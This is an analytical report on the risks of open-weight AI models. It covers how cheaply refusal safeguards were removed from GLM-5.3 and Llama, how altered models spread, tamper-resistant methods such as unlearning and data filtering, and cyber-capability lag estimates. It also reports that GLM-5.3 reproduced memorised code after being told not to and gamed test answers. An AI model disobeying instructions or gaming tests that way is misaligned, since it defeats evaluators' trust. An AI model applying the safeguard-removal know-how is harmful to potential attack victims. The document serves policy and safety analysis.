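The most detailed measurements concern GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic and reported the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They made an altered copy and compared it with the official model on three standard sets of harmful requests. The official model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. The altered copy refused about 3%, 2% and 12% on the three sets, according to *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, an article in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. The copy did as well as the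 official model on science questions and scored only a few per cent lower on some of the cyber tests.

The alteration took about 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost roughly $4,400. Most of that may have been due to inexperience. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, points to a footnote in which Anthropic estimates that a team that had done it before would need about 600 hours, or $1,200.

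Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, points out that a case for keeping weights private suits Anthropic commercially. But the central finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Kumari (2026) notes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that several developers released altered versions within days of the model's launch. The maker of one version claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic measured. Safeguards are even easier to remove from smaller models. Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, as they reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Google told them that this was a known problem for all open models. The American standards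 agency NIST came to the same view when it assessed GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. It found GLM-5.2 potentially better at resisting jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

FAR.AI estimates that altering GLM-5.3 costs more than defeating the safeguards of hosted models such as Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an altered model keeps working, whereas a company can repair its safeguards after a jailbreak. Once one person has paid to alter the model and put it online, everyone else can get it for free.

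In some cases, GLM-5.3 refused little even before its weights were changed. Fasano and colleagues also tried two simple methods that did not alter the weights, and the model complied with harmful cyber requests 64% of the time with the first and 92% with the second. Neither worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, partly because Anthropic's API does not allow the second. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the official GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 offensive cyber scenarios set by the testing company Irregular. The kind of request probably explains the gap between that result and a refusal rate above 90%, because standard test sets consist of openly harmful requests, whereas a simulated break-in looks much like a security tester's work.

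How much premise 2 matters therefore depends on premise 1, because publication removes only the safeguards the company would otherwise have kept. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, several layers of safeguards that take specialists hours to defeat would be lost. A company with safeguards as weak as Grok's would lose much less by publishing, though it would also lose the ability to improve them later.

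### The spread of altered models

Hugging Face listed about 600 altered models of one common type in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that there were over 6,500 by July under a slightly wider set of labels.

A more careful count, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) for 10a Labs, separates original altered models from the copies others made of them. Garcia and colleagues found 3,471 originals uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper machines. Until November 2025, about 89 new originals appeared each month. After software that automates the work became available, the rate rose to about 338. This increase is clearer than the totals, which are rough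 because Garcia and colleagues counted uploads and relied on an AI classifier whose accuracy they did not check. A year earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had already identified 11,598 altered models by a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*.

Demand is harder to measure. The developer of one removal tool told the Financial Times that models made with it had been downloaded 13 million times. Even if that figure is right, one person can download many models, and many people who download them mean no harm. Garcia and colleagues looked at 1,643 programs that use or recommend altered models. They classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

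Removing a model's refusals once took an expert, which protected against people with bad intentions but no technical skill. Safeguards on hosted models stop these people most reliably. Now that altered models are shared, such people can download one, and many of the small ones run on an ordinary computer. About 41% of the entries in Garcia and colleagues' collection were in the size range that runs most readily on consumer graphics cards and laptops.

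### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI also released in 2025 and that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could not have made anyone switch to a corrected model.

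Once weights are published, too many copies exist for a recall to work. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted more than 3 billion downloads of them between November 2023 and March 2026. Many of those are repeat downloads by automated systems, but a recall would have to reach every copy that somebody kept. Deleting the original upload does not remove those copies. One account that had published 936 compressed copies of altered models later disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues report that other copies survive elsewhere.

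The permanence of a release matters most when a danger is discovered late. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself before it published the weights at the end of August. The main outside assessments came afterwards, from the US government on 17 September, Anthropic on 29 September and Irregular by the end of October. They came too late to affect whether the model was available and could only help defenders prepare. Testing an open model before release is also incomplete in a way that testing a hosted model isn't, because people can fine-tune the published weights to add harmful abilities that the developer never measured.

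A developer cannot recall weights once they are published, but some of the dangers they pose fade with time. A model's skill at finding software flaws is less useful to an attacker once people have repaired the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to make a toxin does not go out of date in the same way, so the inability to recall the weights is a stronger reason not to publish a model that can provide it.

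### The obstacles that remain

A licence is the weakest obstacle to deliberate misuse, because a person who is prepared to commit fraud will not be deterred by a breach of contract. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that, by share of Hugging Face downloads, licences with rules on acceptable use are replacing unrestricted ones. Such rules do influence firms that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and those firms serve many users.

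Repositories can make altered models harder to find by refusing to host them. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber work. In November, Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 by the same maker still there, available to anyone who accepted some conditions, along with similar models from other people. Hugging Face did not explain why it had treated them differently. Its policy is ambiguous about such models, since a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models in their sample under its content policy, and the flagged models carried a warning label on their pages.

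Stricter policing would probably reduce casual misuse. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues counted, so a platform could do more by acting on a few such accounts than by pursuing the thousand or so people who make the originals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everybody was a different matter. Takedowns would inconvenience such criminals only briefly. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that he was already working to keep it available if platforms took altered models down.

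Hosting services could do more, because they control access. A developer can run a guarded service and also publish the weights. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held the weights back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that any protection Z.ai adds to its own service ends when someone runs the weights on other hardware. Hosts also have to be willing to filter. The nonprofit AI Forensics audited image-editing demonstrations hosted on Hugging Face and found that only 3% had any check on their output, as Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reported. Even a careful host can protect the public only from its own customers, and those who dislike its rules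 can look for a laxer host.

The cost of hardware is the biggest barrier for the largest models, which cause the most concern. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimates that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes eight data-centre chips. That equipment costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. An efficient user would probably pay less, because such machines can work on many requests at once. Still, a bill in the thousands is enough to deter a teenager with a grudge, though it would hardly trouble a government or a criminal group like ShinyHunters, which lives on extortion.

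The need for skill and hardware limits access to altered models only until someone offers one as a service. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reported in September that a start-up had begun selling access to an altered GLM-5.3 through an API, and Garcia and colleagues describe a larger company that sells several altered models the same way. Customers still need an account, and the company could monitor them and cut them off. Some of the control lost through publication is therefore available again, but to firms that attract customers by promising fewer refusals.

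## Safeguards that can be built into the weights

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, relays an argument that refusal training is often only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A developer could instead try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. An attacker who removed its refusals would gain little, because the model might answer a question about growing a virus but would get the answer wrong. If developers could do this reliably, premise 2 would be false for the harms concerned, because every copy of the weights would retain the safeguard.

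Anyone who has the weights can undo these safeguards by teaching the model what it lacks, given enough examples and computing power. Tamper resistance can only make this harder. The developer hopes that restoring the knowledge will be too expensive, or that it will require the expertise the attacker wanted from the model.

### Changing a finished model

The least expensive approach, called unlearning, starts with a model that already has the harmful knowledge. The developer trains it further on harmful and harmless examples so that it does badly on the former and as well as before on the latter. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text and keeps that activity steady on harmless text. Other methods simulate an attacker during training, repeatedly trying to restore the harmful ability and adjusting the weights so that these attempts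 fail.

The resulting model behaves as if it were ignorant, and it can resist people who only type prompts, but it does much worse against people who can change the weights. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when other researchers do the attacking, the best methods last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The gap is probably due in part to inventors training their models against a narrow class of attacks, while outsiders try others. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

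Even harmless fine-tuning can undo the protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that circuit breaking rapidly lost its effect when they trained the protected model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the forbidden subject. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Stability AI tried the other approach, filtering the training data, in November 2022. It removed images that a classifier judged likely to be pornographic, then trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on the rest. Mostaque told users that an open model could not include both children and sexual content, since anyone could ask it to combine them. The company removed the sexual images rather than those of children because a model that could not draw children would have been of little use for ordinary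 illustration.

The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew bodies badly. They were also angry about a separate change that made it harder to imitate named artists. Within two weeks Stability AI released version 2.1, made by training 2.0 further on images selected with a much looser filter. Some users fine-tuned the model on nude pictures, and many others stayed with version 1.5, which already did what they wanted.

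Stability AI's filter was probably too crude, but a precise one could also have been undone after release. Anyone could restore the missing ability by training the model on nude pictures, which are easy to find online.

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on language models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got unfiltered text. For others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats, a subject where the missing material should be harder to replace.

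Their filter had up to two stages. In the first, a language model listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, and more than 90% of documents passed without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents and separated those on dangerous subjects from harmless biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

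The researchers tested what knowledge the models retained with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as the mutations that let bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The questions are a proxy for knowledge of weapons but are not dangerous themselves. The public version of this test is easily exploited, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format that prevented the model from comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tasks unrelated to biology, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

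The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subjects. The attack took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models were still resistant at the end, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added to finished models had withstood.

That is a large improvement, but 17 hours on two chips is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the real obstacle to be good training data, noting that the documents and test questions they used cost another team more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker would not need the test questions, and could download published papers without understanding them. Their argument is more convincing for practical knowledge that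 few people have and nobody publishes.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstract.

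O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is a good answer when the user needs a single fact, but it is less reassuring when a novice needs to know which papers matter and how to combine them, because a model with a search tool could help with both. A model that lacks knowledge of the subject may also search badly, as human novices do, but *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

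O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in its knowledge. They rewrote the documents to include errors and mixed them into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing.

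### Finer filters

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of useful text and can still miss dangerous fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from English web pages but picked up basic French from occasional phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for filtering single tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. In one version of their method, the model sees the medical words in a document but does not learn to predict them. The other version also replaces each of those words with a blank.

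Filtering worked better in larger models, across a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The largest models with token filtering scored around chance on medical examination questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

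In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the models with token filtering learned to refuse the medical questions they should refuse better than the unfiltered model did, even though their lack of medical knowledge might have made such questions harder to recognise. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that answers medical questions badly.

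### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to get both from one training run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and they collaborated with researchers at Anthropic.

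GRAM needs training text labelled by subject. For every sensitive subject, the developer adds a small module, an extra group of weights, to each layer of the model. When the model processes a virology paper, it uses its general weights and its virology modules together to predict the next word. Training then always adjusts the virology modules but adjusts the general weights only part of the time. On ordinary text, training adjusts the general weights as usual and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology modules, which removes most of what the model learned from the virology papers.

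The developer must choose how often to train the general weights on sensitive text. In the main experiment, the general weights were trained on it half the time. Training them on it more often makes the complete model better at virology, but also spreads that knowledge into weights the developer cannot delete.

In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared it with an ordinary model trained on all the stories. A score of 1 means it predicts a topic as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. With the module for alien encounters in place, the model scored 0.99 on that topic. Without the module for deadlines, it scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, close to the 0.65 of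 a model trained without any such stories. Even a model trained without these stories could predict them fairly well, presumably because they consist mostly of the same words and events as other stories.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting the modules removed knowledge of these subjects nearly as well as filtering did, and did little harm to performance elsewhere. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subjects, both the filtered models and GRAM resisted relearning well, while a model treated with an unlearning method recovered almost all the removed knowledge. GRAM also did better than filtering when half the text had no labels. The general weights learn from unlabelled text too, but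 each subject's module seems to absorb much of what that text contains about the subject.

This attack was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer, and Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover part of the knowledge. In further experiments with models of up to 5 billion weights, the gap between the stripped model and an ordinary one widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues also note that larger stripped models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. This matters for safety because the model's remaining ability determines how much it can help an attacker.

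A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without its virology modules and offer the complete version to vetted users through an API. The developer would have to delete the modules before publication, because users could switch on any that remained, just as they can switch off a filter. So far this is only a possibility. Roland and colleagues have not worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

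### What can be separated

The successful experiments all concern knowledge from a fairly distinct part of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model that can write convincing dialogue can also write insults, and probably scam letters and propaganda, which need fluent prose but very little specialist knowledge.

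Filtering is more promising for technical subjects, but the results are uneven too. *Open Technical Problems* cites evidence that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for some narrower topics. It also mentions that one attempt to use filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to say what went wrong.

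Hacking is harder to isolate than virology because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to break in. The best evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October 2026. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that the weights followed on 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability.

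*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to limit its model's ability to exploit software flaws. The company had noticed this ability improving steadily during later training, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

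| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so by Moonshot's own standard they had some success. But they took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a much better tool for breaking into computers than K3 was.

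This was an imperfect test of whether hacking can be separated from programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a great deal of further training, and K3's weights were already public. The model had therefore learned from whatever security material K3's original training data contained before Moonshot removed such material from the further training. Filtering from the beginning might have achieved more. Still, the score rose by almost 48 points during the filtered training. Unless the filter missed a lot, most of that gain came from the model getting better at programming in general.

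Roland and colleagues' success with cybersecurity is consistent with this. Their cybersecurity data was research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted text like this. A model could predict it badly and still be good at finding mistakes in code.

Hacking skill is also easier to restore than knowledge of pathogens. Published software flaws are plentiful, and a computer can automatically check whether an attack on one works, so anyone with the weights can train the model on as many exercises as they can pay for. Cost is the main obstacle for K3.1 Pro, because training a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes far more hardware than most criminals have. A smaller model of similar ability would lack even that protection.

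Biological weapons are the most promising case for a built-in safeguard. The relevant texts are a small, recognisable part of the training data, most users never need them, and some of the practical knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* are about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro and were never competitive even with other models of their size. Nobody knows whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the chemistry and cell biology that remain in the training data after filtering. Finding out is expensive, because a developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run and may then have to start again.

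## How much harm an open release adds

Publishing a model can remove every safeguard and still do little damage if the people who want to cause harm already have an equally good tool. Premise 3 is that they lack such a tool, so removing the safeguards adds substantial harm. The evidence supports this premise for some releases but not others. OpenAI's gpt-oss probably added little harm in 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gave anyone with the right hardware a hacking ability that other open-weight models lacked, though nobody has measured the damage that followed. The possible harm is far greater in biology, but there is much less evidence about it.

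### Counting only what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure marginal risk against closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other relevant baseline. They give no formula, but for a single kind of attack the idea is easy to write down:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the open model − success rate with the best alternative) × harm per success

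In an invented example, criminals try to break into company networks 1,000 times a year. With the best tool they had before, 3% of the attempts succeeded, and with a new open model 5% do. The release adds 20 successful attacks a year, because 30 of the 50 would have happened anyway. If a rival was going to publish an equally good open model five months later, the first release adds only about 8 attacks in total.

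The formula assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a free and capable model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts rose to 1,500, then 75 would succeed instead of 30, and the release would add 45 attacks. Tests of a model's ability help estimate only the success rate, not the rise in attempts. More people trying was a large part of the problem with Stable Diffusion.

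The "best alternative" means the best tool the attacker can use, and which tool that is depends on how well hosted models are guarded. An open model no better than Grok adds very little harm if the attacker can get past Grok's weak safeguards. If every good hosted model reliably refused that person, the alternative would be a weaker model or a search engine, and the same release would add more harm. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore linked, because the better the companies' safeguards work, the more harm an open release can add. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe just because its developer controls it.

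"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argues that anyone who claims open models are dangerous should identify the attackers and their method, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence that open models increase the risk, consider how people could defend against it, and state what remains uncertain. The paper checks seven earlier studies against this list and finds six incomplete. Those six did not demonstrate an increase in risk, but that does not show there was none.

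Kapoor and colleagues also made preliminary assessments of the marginal risk, rating it considerable for fake sexual images and low for automated searches for software flaws. When they made the second assessment, in February 2024, they knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully used an open model for such searches. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to these tools than attackers, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved a lot since then, so the low rating needs newer evidence.

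### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as harmful as possible. They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars for computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one.

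The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it to answer specialist questions and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

The extra training helped in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. But the altered model beat o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on only one of four in-house tests, and by one point. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In hacking, the training made almost no difference. No model in the comparison, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

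OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that guided the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" ability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk.

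That is probably right, and the method was a clear advance on testing only the version a developer publishes. But the comparison has errors in both directions. The researchers used a version of o3 with its refusals removed to represent what a jailbreaker could get. If o3's real safeguards held, attackers had a worse alternative than that, and gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which would have raised those models' scores and made gpt-oss look less important. Even before the hostile training, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on one test, which asked what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures that specialists had written down from their own work and that cannot be found online. Of the four in-house tests, this is arguably the closest to the practical knowledge that a novice lacks.

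### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about later releases, because open-weight models have improved so much. Researchers usually track these models by how far their capabilities lag behind those of hosted models.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind hosted ones in hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks needed only a technical background, and the hardest needed ten years or more of security experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier.

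AISI also ran a longer test, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. This would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. From both results, it estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

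The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17 on short tasks that both always solved. A lower price matters in the formula because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts.

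Other groups have produced similar figures by different methods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the American standards agency NIST that tests models, combined several benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI averages many benchmarks into a general index of ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate cybersecurity index. The Decoder reported an estimate by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long the hacking tasks they can do would take a human.

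| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, all subjects | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models, hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

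So the lag is probably between four and seven months, and the differences between estimates don't mean much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of the same problem, notes that the first model to pass a given score has often been a bit lucky. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky, and the lag looks longer than it is. The choice of test matters even more. Z.ai says, according to Axios, that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, a hosted model, which would mean there was no lag behind Fable 5 on that test.

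A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability between open and hosted models. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task a model can manage had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models are also 5.7 months behind, they can manage tasks about half as long as the best hosted models can. If progress were slower, the same lag would mean a smaller difference.

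Finally, all these estimates give the age of the hosted model that today's open models match, so we cannot use them to predict when an open model will match today's best hosted one. AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking, which gave some reason to expect that open models would take longer to catch up.

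### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

Kimi K3 did not repeat the jump. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the browser to running any code the attacker chooses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never reached the final stage, while the best hosted models, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test, reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

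On "The Last Ones", K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so by July an open-weight model could take over a small, poorly defended network without human help, provided somebody gave it a way in. Four publicly released hosted models had already done the same, two of them in more than half of their attempts. K3 therefore added a real but modest risk, mainly by letting people do this without a company watching.

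GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published about a month after K3's, was a bigger step. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had it attempt the V8 flaws 410 times, and it built a complete working attack 50 times. Mythos Preview did so 56 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic's success rates are well below those in the joint test, presumably because the set-ups and models differed, so K3's zero cannot be compared directly with GLM-5.3's 50. But Anthropic also ran a private test in which models had to take control of a running program. Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

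The sessions with human researchers were more striking. In one that Kumari describes, a researcher spent less than an hour in total over a day directing GLM-5.3. The model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40. These results show that such work now takes little of a specialist's time, but they don't show what a novice could do, because the people giving the instructions were security specialists.

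CAISI similarly called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released up to then, and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari points out that the American models in that comparison included some that only vetted users could reach. An ordinary criminal in August had no access to Mythos Preview and could choose only among GLM-5.3, weaker open-weight models and public hosted models with safeguards on. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 over those alternatives was greater than a four-month lag suggests.

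There is also evidence that GLM-5.3 is less capable than Anthropic's comparison implies. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Memory could inflate its scores on flaws that are already public, such as those in V8, but it cannot explain the new browser flaws the model found for Anthropic's researchers. GLM-5.3 seems to be close to Mythos Preview at building a single attack but well behind the best hosted models at running a long operation.

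### From test scores to victims

All of this evidence is about success rates, mostly in a laboratory. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. The tests don't measure how many people will try or how much each success will harm the victim.

Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on such tests almost certainly lacks skills it would need for a real attack, whereas one that does well may still fail in practice. A poor result is strong evidence only if the testers got the best out of the model. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated open-weight models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. Results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use five times as many, the length of task it could handle rose from about three hours to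 more than ten. A model's success rate can therefore keep rising after release, as users build better tools around it or fine-tune it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise says that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm the model may eventually do.

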